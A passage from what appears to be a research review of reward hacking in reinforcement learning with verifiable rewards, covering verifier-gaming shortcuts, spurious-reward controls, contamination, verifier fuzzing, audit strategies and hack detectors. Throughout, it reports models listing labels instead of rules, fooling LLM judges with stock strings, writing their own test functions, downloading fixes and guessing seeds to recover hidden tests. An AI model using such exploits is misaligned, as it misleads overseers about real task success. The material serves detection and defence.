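*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies the label-listing shortcut described earlier. A model sees some trains, perhaps four in a small version of the task, and must write a logical rule for which ones go east.

| Train | Cars | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| train0 | One red | East |
| train1 | One blue, one red | East |
| train2 | One blue | West |
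| train3 | One green, one blue | West |

A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model could instead answer "train0 goes east; train1 goes east". This list contains no rule, but it labels all four trains correctly, so a verifier that checks only the labels accepts it.

Isomorphic perturbation testing exposes the list in four steps:

1. The model answers once.
2. A program scores the answer on the original trains.
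3. The program gives every train and car a new name but keeps the colours and other attributes. For example, train0 becomes t5.
4. The program scores the same answer on the renamed trains. An answer that passes the original check and fails this one is a shortcut.

The red-car rule still classifies t5 as eastbound. The list contains only the names train0 and train1, which are no longer in use, so it classifies no train as eastbound and fails. The tester has to rename the trains after the model answers; otherwise the model could list the new names and pass.

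Some shortcuts look more like rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has a certain named car, or another named car, and so on through the examples. Renaming the cars exposes this shortcut too, but it would not expose an answer that lists the trains by description, such as "a train goes east if it has only one red car, or one blue and one red". A new eastbound train with a green car and a red car would show that this answer fails, because the train fits neither description.

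| Answer | Original trains | Renamed trains | New train (green and red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a red car | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| List of names | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| List of descriptions | Pass | Pass | Fail |

### Which models took the shortcut

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four difficulty levels. The last column below is the sum of shortcuts and genuine solutions, which is the score a label-checking verifier would have given.

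| Model | Shortcuts, easier 500 tasks | Shortcuts, harder 500 tasks | Hardest level, genuine rules | Hardest level, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% | 77% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% | 5% |
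| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% | 2% |

GPT-5 nano would have ranked far above GPT-5 on the hardest tasks if a tester had checked only the labels, even though nano found a genuine rule for only 3% of those tasks. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more genuine rules but also more shortcuts.

GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models took no shortcuts, even though they failed most of the hard tasks. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR. The comparison supports this only in part, because two OLMo-3 models had RLVR training and took no shortcuts, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. OLMo-3.1, which had longer RLVR training than OLMo-3, took 13 shortcuts.

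The training experiment is better evidence. It compared two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, each trained for about 500 steps, one with the label-checking verifier and one with the renaming verifier. In the model trained with the label check, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The label score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the model trained with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

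This shows that training with a label-only check can produce the shortcut, at least in one run of one model. The result for the renaming verifier is less conclusive, because the same check was used both to give the reward and to measure success. A model that had learned to list trains by description would also have shown no gap.

### Prompting the starting model properly

Some reported gains disappear when the starting model is tested properly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and compared their starting scores with official or standardised results for the same models. In most of the papers, the starting scores were substantially too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the starting model's official or standardised result.

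The causes were mundane problems such as a poor answer parser, an unsuitable sampling temperature or a low limit on response length. Prompts also affect accuracy. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the official chat template, the standard markup around a conversation, sharply lowered the accuracy of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from training came from the models learning to work with the template.

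*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt. Shao and colleagues also made the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered a Llama model's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so each model needs its own baseline.

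In a fair comparison, the starting model gets a few worked examples in the required format, the recommended sampling settings and the same length limit as the trained model. If the trained model does no better, training has improved performance on the test no more than prompting and settings did.

### Training on coin tosses

A stricter control is to repeat the whole training run with a reward that carries no information. Shao and colleagues gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. In separate runs, they rewarded any response with something in the answer box, or only answers that matched a wrong label. The table shows how many percentage points each reward added to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy.

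| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Matching a wrong label | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Filled answer box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

Training with correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than training with random rewards. A developer who had tested only correct rewards might have credited the verifier with the whole gain.

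Random rewards helped the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B but usually left Llama and OLMo2 models unchanged or worse. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the training cutoff of every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues suggest that training amplified the model's existing tendency to write code in its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. After training on random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%.

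For a composite reward, the filled-box run is as useful as the random one because it estimates how much of the gain the format component could have produced without any check on correctness. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report both controls and test more than one model family. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

### The dispute over contamination

Wu and colleagues offered a simpler explanation for Qwen's gains: contamination, meaning that the benchmark problems had appeared in the model's pretraining data. To check for it, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

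| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen's continuations contained the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% of those from LiveMathBench. A model normally can't solve a problem from only part of its text, so this is strong evidence of MATH-500 contamination.

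To test whether contamination caused the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most small gains, which faded as the problems became longer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the gains from random rewards to memorisation.

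Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule that limits each update, to explain how a model can learn from random rewards. Without clipping, the rewards push each token's probability up as often as down, so the pushes should cancel. With a typical limit of 20%, updates to a token with a probability of 50% are clipped once that probability rises above 60% or falls below 40%. A token at 85% would have to reach 102% to hit its upper limit, so only its lower limit can apply. Clipping therefore removes some of the downward pushes on such a token but none of the upward ones, which makes likely tokens likelier. On a contaminated benchmark, those tokens may form a memorised solution.

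Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They prove a bound on the effect of clipping and argue that the effect is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. In their account, stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped Llama on two types of logic puzzle, although Llama almost never wrote code to solve them.

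The newest experiments complicate all of these accounts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on selected, task-focused data. They trained both on the same responses to synthetic arithmetic problems, with the same random rewards. With one set of responses, the earlier checkpoint gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both checkpoints, so that number cannot explain the difference.

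The prompt also affected accuracy. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

Because the problems were synthetic, memorised test items cannot account for all the gains. Familiarity with that type of problem might still explain them, since the later checkpoint had just trained on task-focused material. Gupta and Joshi regard the mechanism as unresolved, but developers can use the random-reward control without knowing it. If random rewards produce most of a gain, that gain is not evidence that the real reward taught the model to reason.

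### Seeds and paired comparisons

The score from a single run can also be misleading by chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used for sampling tokens. Accuracy varied by 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, and varied most on small benchmarks. AIME 2024, for example, has 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper recommends averaging at least ten runs.

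Averaging removes sampling noise, but the score still depends on which 30 questions the benchmark contains. Averaging also doesn't show how much the score would change if the developer trained the model again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that results varied more across three training runs differing only in their seed than they did with any change to the data or method. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), by contrast, found a standard deviation of at most about one point across three runs on coding problems. Developers therefore need to measure the variation between runs in their own setting.

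Random-reward controls especially need repeated runs. In one of Mao and colleagues' tests, the later checkpoint started at 13.5% and gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but its best run reached 80%.

Comparing two models question by question makes better use of a small test. Suppose an original model answers 80 of 200 questions correctly and a trained model 92, a gain of 6 points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval would run from about −4 to +16. Now suppose that the trained model is right on 20 questions the original got wrong, and wrong on 8 the original got right. The standard error of the gain is

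√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b and c are the counts of 20 and 8, and n is 200. This gives 2.6 points and an interval from about 1 to 11. The same data now favour a real difference, because the questions on which both models did equally well no longer add noise.

Paired results can also reveal losses that average accuracy can miss. Gupta and Joshi describe models trained to agree with their own majority answers. Three such models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it on only 0.7%, yet their average accuracy held steady or improved. This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on problems it usually solved and stops solving those it solved occasionally.

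### What a drop or a pass leaves open

A fall in accuracy on new material does not establish reward hacking, because the model may lack the necessary knowledge. Tarek and Beheshti explain their Llama model's poor results on unfamiliar health questions this way. A tester can check this explanation by putting the relevant facts in the prompt. If the trained model's accuracy then recovers, its reasoning was probably not at fault.

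An unfamiliar answer format can cause the same drop in score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes a model that reasoned in Greek as intended but, in 70% of responses, left out the answer line its scorer needed. Further training on the format reduced this to 26%. A scorer that accepts any clear answer can distinguish a missing answer line from a failure to solve the problem.

Passing an out-of-distribution test can also mislead, because an exploit of a grader still works on new questions scored by the same grader. GPT-5 nano's lists would have passed the label check on new trains and at harder levels.

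Changing the grader may not expose reward hacking if the new grader shares the old one's weakness. In the judge experiments by Liu and colleagues, models that learned to refuse requests also fooled stronger judges, even on held-out prompts.

The table gives the most likely reading of some common patterns. Each assumes that the difference is larger than the variation between seeds.

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What it leaves open |
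|---|---|---|
| Gain on an old benchmark but not on comparable items written after the cutoff | Memorised test items | Whether the new items are harder |
| Trained model only matches a well-prompted starting model | Training taught the format | Whether it helps on harder items |
| Random rewards give a similar gain | Training brought out an existing ability or habit | Whether the cause is contamination |
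| Answers pass the original check but fail after relabelling | A shortcut that relies on names | How the model learned it |
| Gain on the training task but none in a new domain | A narrow gain | Whether it is real, and whether knowledge or format is missing |
| Gain on fresh and harder items, with the training grader | The gain is not memorisation | An exploit of the grader |
| Gain on fresh, relabelled and harder items, well above both controls, with a different kind of grader | Better performance on the intended task | Weaknesses that the graders share |

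## Auditing the reward with independent graders

An audit checks a reward with methods that the reward itself does not use, so it can catch exploits that an out-of-distribution test with the same grader misses. Developers can attack the scoring software before training, run a limited number of more reliable checks during training, and regrade saved answers afterwards.

### Fuzzing a verifier before training

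Fuzzing tests software by feeding a program many awkward inputs to find the ones it mishandles. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote two versions of each of three verifiers, one containing mistakes that programmers plausibly make and one applying strict rules. Both versions graded the same deliberately wrong answers. One of the three verifiers checked tool calls written in JSON, a structured text format.

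| Verifier | Main defects in the faulty version | Wrong answers accepted | Effect of one important fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | Took the first number anywhere in the response, accepted nearby values | 83% | Requiring a marked final answer: 83% to 23% |
| Tool calls | Checked that the required fields existed but not what they contained | 87% | Checking the values: 75% to 37% |
| Short programs | Ran only the visible tests, accepted printed text as a result | 56% | Requiring a returned value: 55% to 26% |

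The strict versions accepted none of the wrong answers, which is unsurprising because Ray generated those answers to trigger defects that the strict versions avoid. The results of applying the fixes step by step are more informative. For example, once the maths verifier required a marked answer, a check for contradictory final answers removed no errors.

Ray also tested three open-source checkers. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right number in prose without giving a final answer in the required form. Whether this is a defect depends on what the developer meant to reward. A checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of the 60 but could read only 76% of all responses, compared with 90% for math-verify. A third checker, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls because it could not read any of them, so this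 result does not show that it can recognise a wrong call.

Ray ran a simple search over a fixed pool of answer templates rather than training a language model. In 94 of 100 trials, the search found an exploit of the faulty maths verifier within two tries. The pool already contained exploits, so this shows how quickly a search using reward feedback can find them, but not how often a real policy would produce them.

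### A procedure with negative controls

A negative control is a response that deserves no credit, so any credit it earns reveals a fault in the scoring. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes several such faults from training a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

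Testing a reward with a program that always gives the same answer does not expose every fault. One cryptography environment scored programs by multiplying the share of valid cases they accepted by the share of invalid cases they rejected. A program that always answers "valid" scores 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Youden's J, which adds the two shares and subtracts 1, gives both programs zero on average.

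A developer could combine these controls with fuzzing as follows:

1. Write an empty response, a string of random characters, one fixed answer for every question, a random choice among the allowed answers, and the required template with nothing in it. For an LLM judge, add stock openers such as "Thought process:".
2. Score them on a few hundred problems with the same prompts, answer extraction and settings that training will use.
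3. Record every component of the reward as well as the total. An empty template may earn its format points, but it should earn nothing for correctness or reasoning.
4. Score correct answers in several layouts to find the ones that the verifier rejects or cannot read.
5. Damage correct answers in known ways, for instance by changing a sign or deleting a step, and check that the score falls.
6. Fix the faults, then repeat all the tests, because a repair can create new errors.

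The third step would have exposed the guessing exploit in the earlier multiple-choice example before training.

The exact wording of a control matters. Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for strings of the same type. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone opening brace on 84.7% of problems but "Thought process:" on only 3.2%. Blocking one string may achieve little. In two runs where the researchers blocked the trick that the model had exploited first, the model exploited a different one instead, and the exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original run.

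Zarov and colleagues had the same experience with software tasks. After they removed the solutions from the project history in one environment, a later audit found that the model had downloaded the project or its fix from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged 0.58, against 0.05 for the rest. The team therefore audited its environments every one to three days during training and made 305 fixes in 114 of them. The team first found many types of fault in the model's rollouts rather than in code review, so audits before training will probably miss some.

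### Auditing the audit

An automated audit can also report faults that do not exist. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the tasks. The model wrote passing patches for 14 tasks, but for three of those, every passing patch was a correct fix. Rajan identified the real exploits by running each patch alongside the reference solution and comparing the results.

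That left 11 hackable tasks, or 22%. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as attacker, the average over three runs was 58%. These rates include any difference in behaviour from the reference, even one a user might not mind. If only differences on inputs the task described are counted, the rates fall to 8% and 22% respectively. A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker and the definition of a hack as well as on the tests.

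Tests added to repair hackable tasks also need auditing. When a language model wrote such tests, 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result failed the correct solution, so they would have penalised right answers. In one run, an LLM judge concluded that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

Rajan also damaged the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks, much as in the fifth step above. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, including one that gave full marks to a table whose locations were not numbers. Automated attackers had exploited none of these five graders, so deliberate damage can reveal faults that a search for exploits misses.

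### Removing a hack's reward or reversing it

During training, a reliable check may be too slow or expensive to run on every response. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied how to allocate a limited number of such checks among responses that a less expensive verifier has accepted. How much the checks help depends on the reward a response receives when it is caught hacking.

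Suppose GRPO samples four responses, the cheap verifier accepts two, and both of those are hacks. The table shows three ways of treating them.

| Treatment of the two hacks | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Caught hacks get 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Caught hacks get −1 | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

A reward of 0 treats a hack like any other failure and only removes the training signal that favored it. The policy remains as likely to hack as before, and training still makes hacks in unaudited groups more likely. A reward of −1 reverses the signal, so training makes the hacks less likely. It also makes the two failed responses more likely, which is useful only because it takes probability away from the hacks.

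In general, if a pass earns a and a failure earns b, the reversing reward is 2b − a. In this example, any reward below 0 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The size of the negative reward matters in groups that also contain correct answers or uncaught hacks. With a composite reward, the reversal is exact only if all the failures have the same total, so a length term that varies between them would make it inexact.

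### Why groups with few passes come first

An uncaught hack gains most when few other responses in its group pass. If k of K responses pass, each pass has the advantage

√((K − k) / k)

In a group of 16, each passing response has an advantage of 1.7 if four pass and 0.6 if twelve pass. Suppose a developer can make only twelve checks and every accepted response is a hack. The checks could cover three groups with four passes each or one group with twelve. Either choice reverses twelve advantages, but the advantages in the groups with four passes are three times as large.

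Li and colleagues therefore sort the groups by number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. They prove that this leaves the least total advantage on hacks in a single update, among methods that choose whole groups by pass count and give every caught hack the same reward. The proof assumes that a check is worth no more in a group with more passes.

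Checks on these groups also found hacks more often. In the first five steps of the LeetCode runs, 55% to 63% of these checks caught a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of checks on randomly chosen groups. A problem that few responses pass is probably hard, so more of its passes come from cheating.

### Results on LeetCode and Countdown-Code

The LeetCode experiments trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A response could cheat by defining its own test function, which the weaker verifier would run. The strong check ran the problem's real tests instead. The Countdown-Code experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on the arithmetic task described earlier. About a quarter of responses were already hacks when the audits began, and each run lasted 40 steps. All audits in the table below used the reversing reward. Their budget was 33% of accepted responses for LeetCode and 28% for Countdown-Code.

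| Task and audit method | Seeds | Hacking in the last 10 steps | Strong checks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode, fewest passes first | 3 | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |
| LeetCode, random groups | 3 | 36% to 52% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| LeetCode, random single responses | 3 | 46% to 56% | About 2,650 |
| LeetCode, no audit | 1 | 53% | 0 |
| Countdown-Code, fewest passes first | 3 | Below 1% | 1,393 to 1,403 |
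| Countdown-Code, random groups | 1 | 50% | 2,368 |

On LeetCode, auditing the groups with the fewest passes required about half as much checking as random audits, because hacking soon disappeared and left fewer accepted responses to check. Choosing these groups helped only in combination with the reversing reward. When caught hacks received the failure reward instead, hacking remained at 46% with audits of the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step and at 42% with audits of eight random groups, with one seed each.

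Suppressing the hacks did not always make the model better at the task. On unseen LeetCode problems, accuracy did not differ detectably between auditing the groups with the fewest passes first and auditing random groups. On unseen Countdown-Code problems, the model trained with fewest-passes-first audits was 5.3 points more accurate than the one trained with random audits. Its accuracy also stayed within about two points of a full audit's in all three seeds, with 28% as many checks.

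Random audits can work if each correction is scaled up to make up for the hacks the audit misses. In Countdown-Code, one such method brought hacking below 1% in three seeds, but the resulting models were 6 to 12 points less accurate on unseen problems. The corrections are right on average but noisy in any one update, and Li and colleagues' comparisons suggest that this noise caused the drop in accuracy.

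They also tested an adapted version of the correction proposed in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*. In Countdown-Code, hacking rose from about 25% to 65% with the full correction, but fell to 15% without the step that protects overall acceptance. This result comes from one seed and applies only to the adaptation, since the original rule had made the policy collapse within one step. Even so, it suggests that success on the small digit task may not carry over to other settings.

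On LeetCode, checking 20% of accepted responses still suppressed hacking in two seeds, but checking 10% left it at 40% and 45%. Each run took about two hours on one GPU. The strong checks were easy to run in both tasks, so the experiments only simulate a shortage of them. The experiments also assume that the strong check is always right. In any audit, hacks that the check misses would keep their reward.

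### Regrading saved answers after training

After training, a developer can save a model's answers and grade them again with other scorers. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) does this with versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on mathematics or code. Each run used only one reward, so the study tests whether scorers agree about a gain, not how a weighted sum of rewards behaves.

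The five mathematics scorers were an exact text match, a numerical match, a test of symbolic equality and two LLM judges, one with 72 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. A problem counted as solved if the scorer accepted at least one of 32 answers. Seven trained models gained 28 to 33 percentage points over the original model, and the five estimates for any one model differed by at most 1.1 points. The model trained against the smaller judge gained 33.0 points when scored by that judge and 32.9 when scored by exact match. If it had learned to fool the judge, the gain under the judge should have been clearly higher.

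This agreement makes an exploit specific to one scorer unlikely, but all five scorers used the same saved answers and reference solutions. The original model's score of 61% to 65% is puzzlingly low. In a separate run, the larger judge gave an untrained Llama model 95% on mathematics with the same number of attempts. If the prompt or a length limit lowered the original Qwen model's score, all five scorers would have measured an inflated gain.

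On code, only the two judges provided usable scores for the trained models. The original model had already scored 96.0% and 95.5% with them, so the largest possible gains were 4.0 and 4.5 points. The three trained models gained between 0.2 and 1.4 points, or one to six of the 421 problems. Two runs that differed only in their seed gained two and six problems under the smaller judge, and three each under the larger one. Fetanat did not save the verdicts on individual problems, so he could not calculate the uncertainty of these differences, and he does not claim that training improved the model's code.

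When a model gets many attempts at each problem, its score from a lenient judge rises toward the maximum. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, with independent errors. A model that gets a problem wrong in all 32 attempts still has a 1 − 0.95³², or 81%, chance of getting credit for it. Fetanat's companion study, *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), found a related effect with 128 attempts. One model scored 96% according to a judge but 67% after a syntax check removed code that could not run.

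### Four defects in one test harness

Fetanat had planned to score the code by running it as well, but an audit of his own test harness found four defects:

- The harness defined the checking function for one benchmark, HumanEval, but never called it.
- It stored the tests for another, APPS, but never ran them.
- Six analysis scripts counted a program as correct if it passed more than half of its tests.
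- A program could pass by returning an object that claims to equal anything, one of the exploits in the emergent-misalignment experiments.

All four defects could turn failures into passes but never the reverse. Running an empty program through the harness would probably have exposed the first two. Fetanat fixed the defects, withheld the execution scores of all the trained code models, and dropped the three models trained with the harness as their reward.

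He had also planned to measure how far each run's training reward diverged from a reference score. The recorded divergence was zero for exactly those three runs. This was a sign of the faulty harness, but a developer might have taken it as proof that no hacking had occurred.

When a judge and a test suite disagree, the judge may be right. With a repaired harness, the larger judge scored two untrained models more than 80 points higher on MBPP than the tests did. The prompts had omitted the function names that the tests expected. Adding the names raised the share of problems on which Qwen passed the tests at least once in 128 attempts from 12.5% to 79.4%. On HumanEval, whose prompts include the names, the judge's scores were only 5 to 9 points higher than the tests'.

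### What makes a grader independent

Two graders are independent if a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by the other more likely. Using models from different companies does not ensure this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

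n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

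Human raters also disagreed on some of these questions, so the figures may overstate the problem for answers that are clearly right or wrong. But a test on preferences between responses also gave about two effective votes. The three-family panel that Mahmoud and colleagues used to measure rubric exploits may therefore have provided fewer than three effective votes.

Shared errors matter most when one of the graders supplies the training reward. Suppose the training grader and a second grader each accept 10% of wrong answers. Of the wrong answers the training grader accepts, the second grader also accepts 10% if their errors are independent, but about 45% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39. Training rewards answers that the first grader wrongly accepts, so nearly half of the resulting exploits could pass the second grader too.

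Changing the type of grader may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and decision models, a cheaper kind of grader, make correlated errors. The paper suggests several possible causes, but its data are not enough to distinguish between them. For example, all the judges may read criteria literally, or they may lack conventions that human raters leave unstated.

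A grader is more likely to be independent if it relies on different evidence from the training reward. For code, it might run the program instead of reading it. For the medical questions discussed earlier, a clinician could check the reasoning instead of the answer letter. The grader should share as little as possible with the training reward, including the answer extraction, reference answers and rubric, and developers should not use it to choose between checkpoints. They can estimate how closely its errors match the training grader's on a sample of answers that people have checked carefully. The trained model should generate these answers, because the original model may rarely have produced ones that fool both graders.

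## Detecting hacks from responses, reasoning and activations

Developers without a stricter verifier for audits can still look for hacking in how a model reaches its answers. A detector can examine the model's written reasoning, its actions, a network's activations or the logs of a training run. One such signal, the self-internalization gap, needs only the model's own token probabilities. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need responses labeled as hacks or honest work, and those labels are often the weakest part of the evidence.

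### Cutting the reasoning short

A model that copies a leaked answer can still write a page of plausible reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, start from the idea that such a model needs little of that reasoning, because exploiting a loophole is usually easier than solving the problem. Their test measures how early the model could already have earned its reward:

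1. Cut the reasoning in a response at several points.
2. At each cut, add the marker that ends the reasoning and make the model answer at once. For mathematics, sample five answers.
3. Score these answers with the training reward and take the average.
4. Plot the averages against the share of the reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.
5. Flag the response if its area exceeds the average for the model before training.

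One of their questions asks how many of the triangles formed by the corners of a cube are irregular. The correct answer, 24, appears before the question, disguised as a problem number. The trained model reasons to a wrong answer, then switches to 24 at the end as if correcting itself. The table uses invented figures to show how the test separates such a response from an honest one.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
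|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.275 |
| Copied answer | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.975 |

If the original model averages 0.4, the test flags only the second response. With a composite reward, a developer should score only correctness at each cut, because shortening the reasoning also changes the format and length scores.

Wang and colleagues trained models on problems with planted loopholes. In mathematics, the prompt leaked the answer or the verifier accepted any negative number. In programming, the prompt contained a solution or the verifier accepted any program with the word "else". The researchers labelled a response a hack if it lost its reward when they replaced the hint with a wrong one or the flawed verifier with a sound one.

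They compared the truncated-reasoning test with a monitor, a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for cheating. They scored both by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) and recall (the share of hacks that are flagged). For a three-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, the test scored nearly 1.0 in mathematics and the monitor about 0.7. In programming, the test scored about 0.6 and the monitor below 0.1.

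The negative-number loophole shows why reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal a hack. One model reasoned to 22 and then answered −22, so its reasoning looked like the reasoning in any other attempt. When the researchers forced models trained with this loophole to answer early, those answers were negative too.

### False alarms on easy problems

An early correct answer is weak evidence of hacking if the problem is easy. The model may be able to answer correctly without writing any reasoning, in which case a long explanation produces the same flat curve as a copied answer. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this effect on questions known to have no loophole and raising the threshold accordingly.

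Guessable questions cause a similar problem. The researchers noticed that models relied less on their written reasoning after training on multiple-choice questions or on the truth-teller puzzles described earlier. For the medical questions, a high score would therefore show that the reasoning did not determine the answer letter, but not whether the model had guessed, cheated or known the treatment.

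The test can also miss hacks. If the original model already exploits leaks, its average score is high, which raises the threshold. If a model writes no reasoning, there is nothing to cut, and the smallest programming model had learned to write none. Using the score as a training penalty would probably teach models to hack only at the end of their reasoning, though the researchers did not test this.

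Reading the model's reasoning works better when the exploit requires working something out. When the leaked answer was given as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, the model had to solve it in writing, and a large monitor could detect this. A developer could reasonably run both tests.

Wang and colleagues also used the scores to search for an unknown loophole. They grouped responses by score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and it identified the leaked problem number. However, they had told the model in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question, so the search was easier than the one a developer would face.

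### Judges that read transcripts

The simplest detector is a language model that reads a transcript and estimates the probability of hacking. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of hacks and clean responses to test such judges. Its main test used 5,021 transcripts from six of them. Each judge saw the task, the response and any tool calls, but not the source or the label, and gave a score from 0 to 100.

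The table covers the five judges that scored all six datasets. AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen hack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other columns use a cutoff of 50.

| Judge | AUROC | Clean responses flagged | Accuracy, tool-use datasets | Accuracy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
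| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four stronger judges were 11 to 16 points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents use tools over many turns, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. These datasets also differ from the others in length, type of hack and labelling method, so tool use may not be the cause. But agents produce transcripts like these in deployment, and the high overall scores are weak evidence of how well a judge would handle them.

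Even a low false-alarm rate creates a lot of review work when hacks are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of hacks and flags 2.2% of clean transcripts. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain hacks, the judge flags 90 of those and about 218 clean ones, so fewer than a third of its flags are correct.

People then have to check the flags, as Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) did in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of long engineering tasks. Language models read all 2,912 attempts by 14 AI models, and the researchers checked by hand every finding they counted. They found that the model had tried an exploit in 38 attempts (1.3%). One model, for example, tried to recover hidden test data by guessing the seeds that had generated it. Only eight of the 38 had earned any score, which the researchers reset to zero. Checking flags by hand removes false alarms but does not find hacks that the language models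 missed, so the true rate could be higher.
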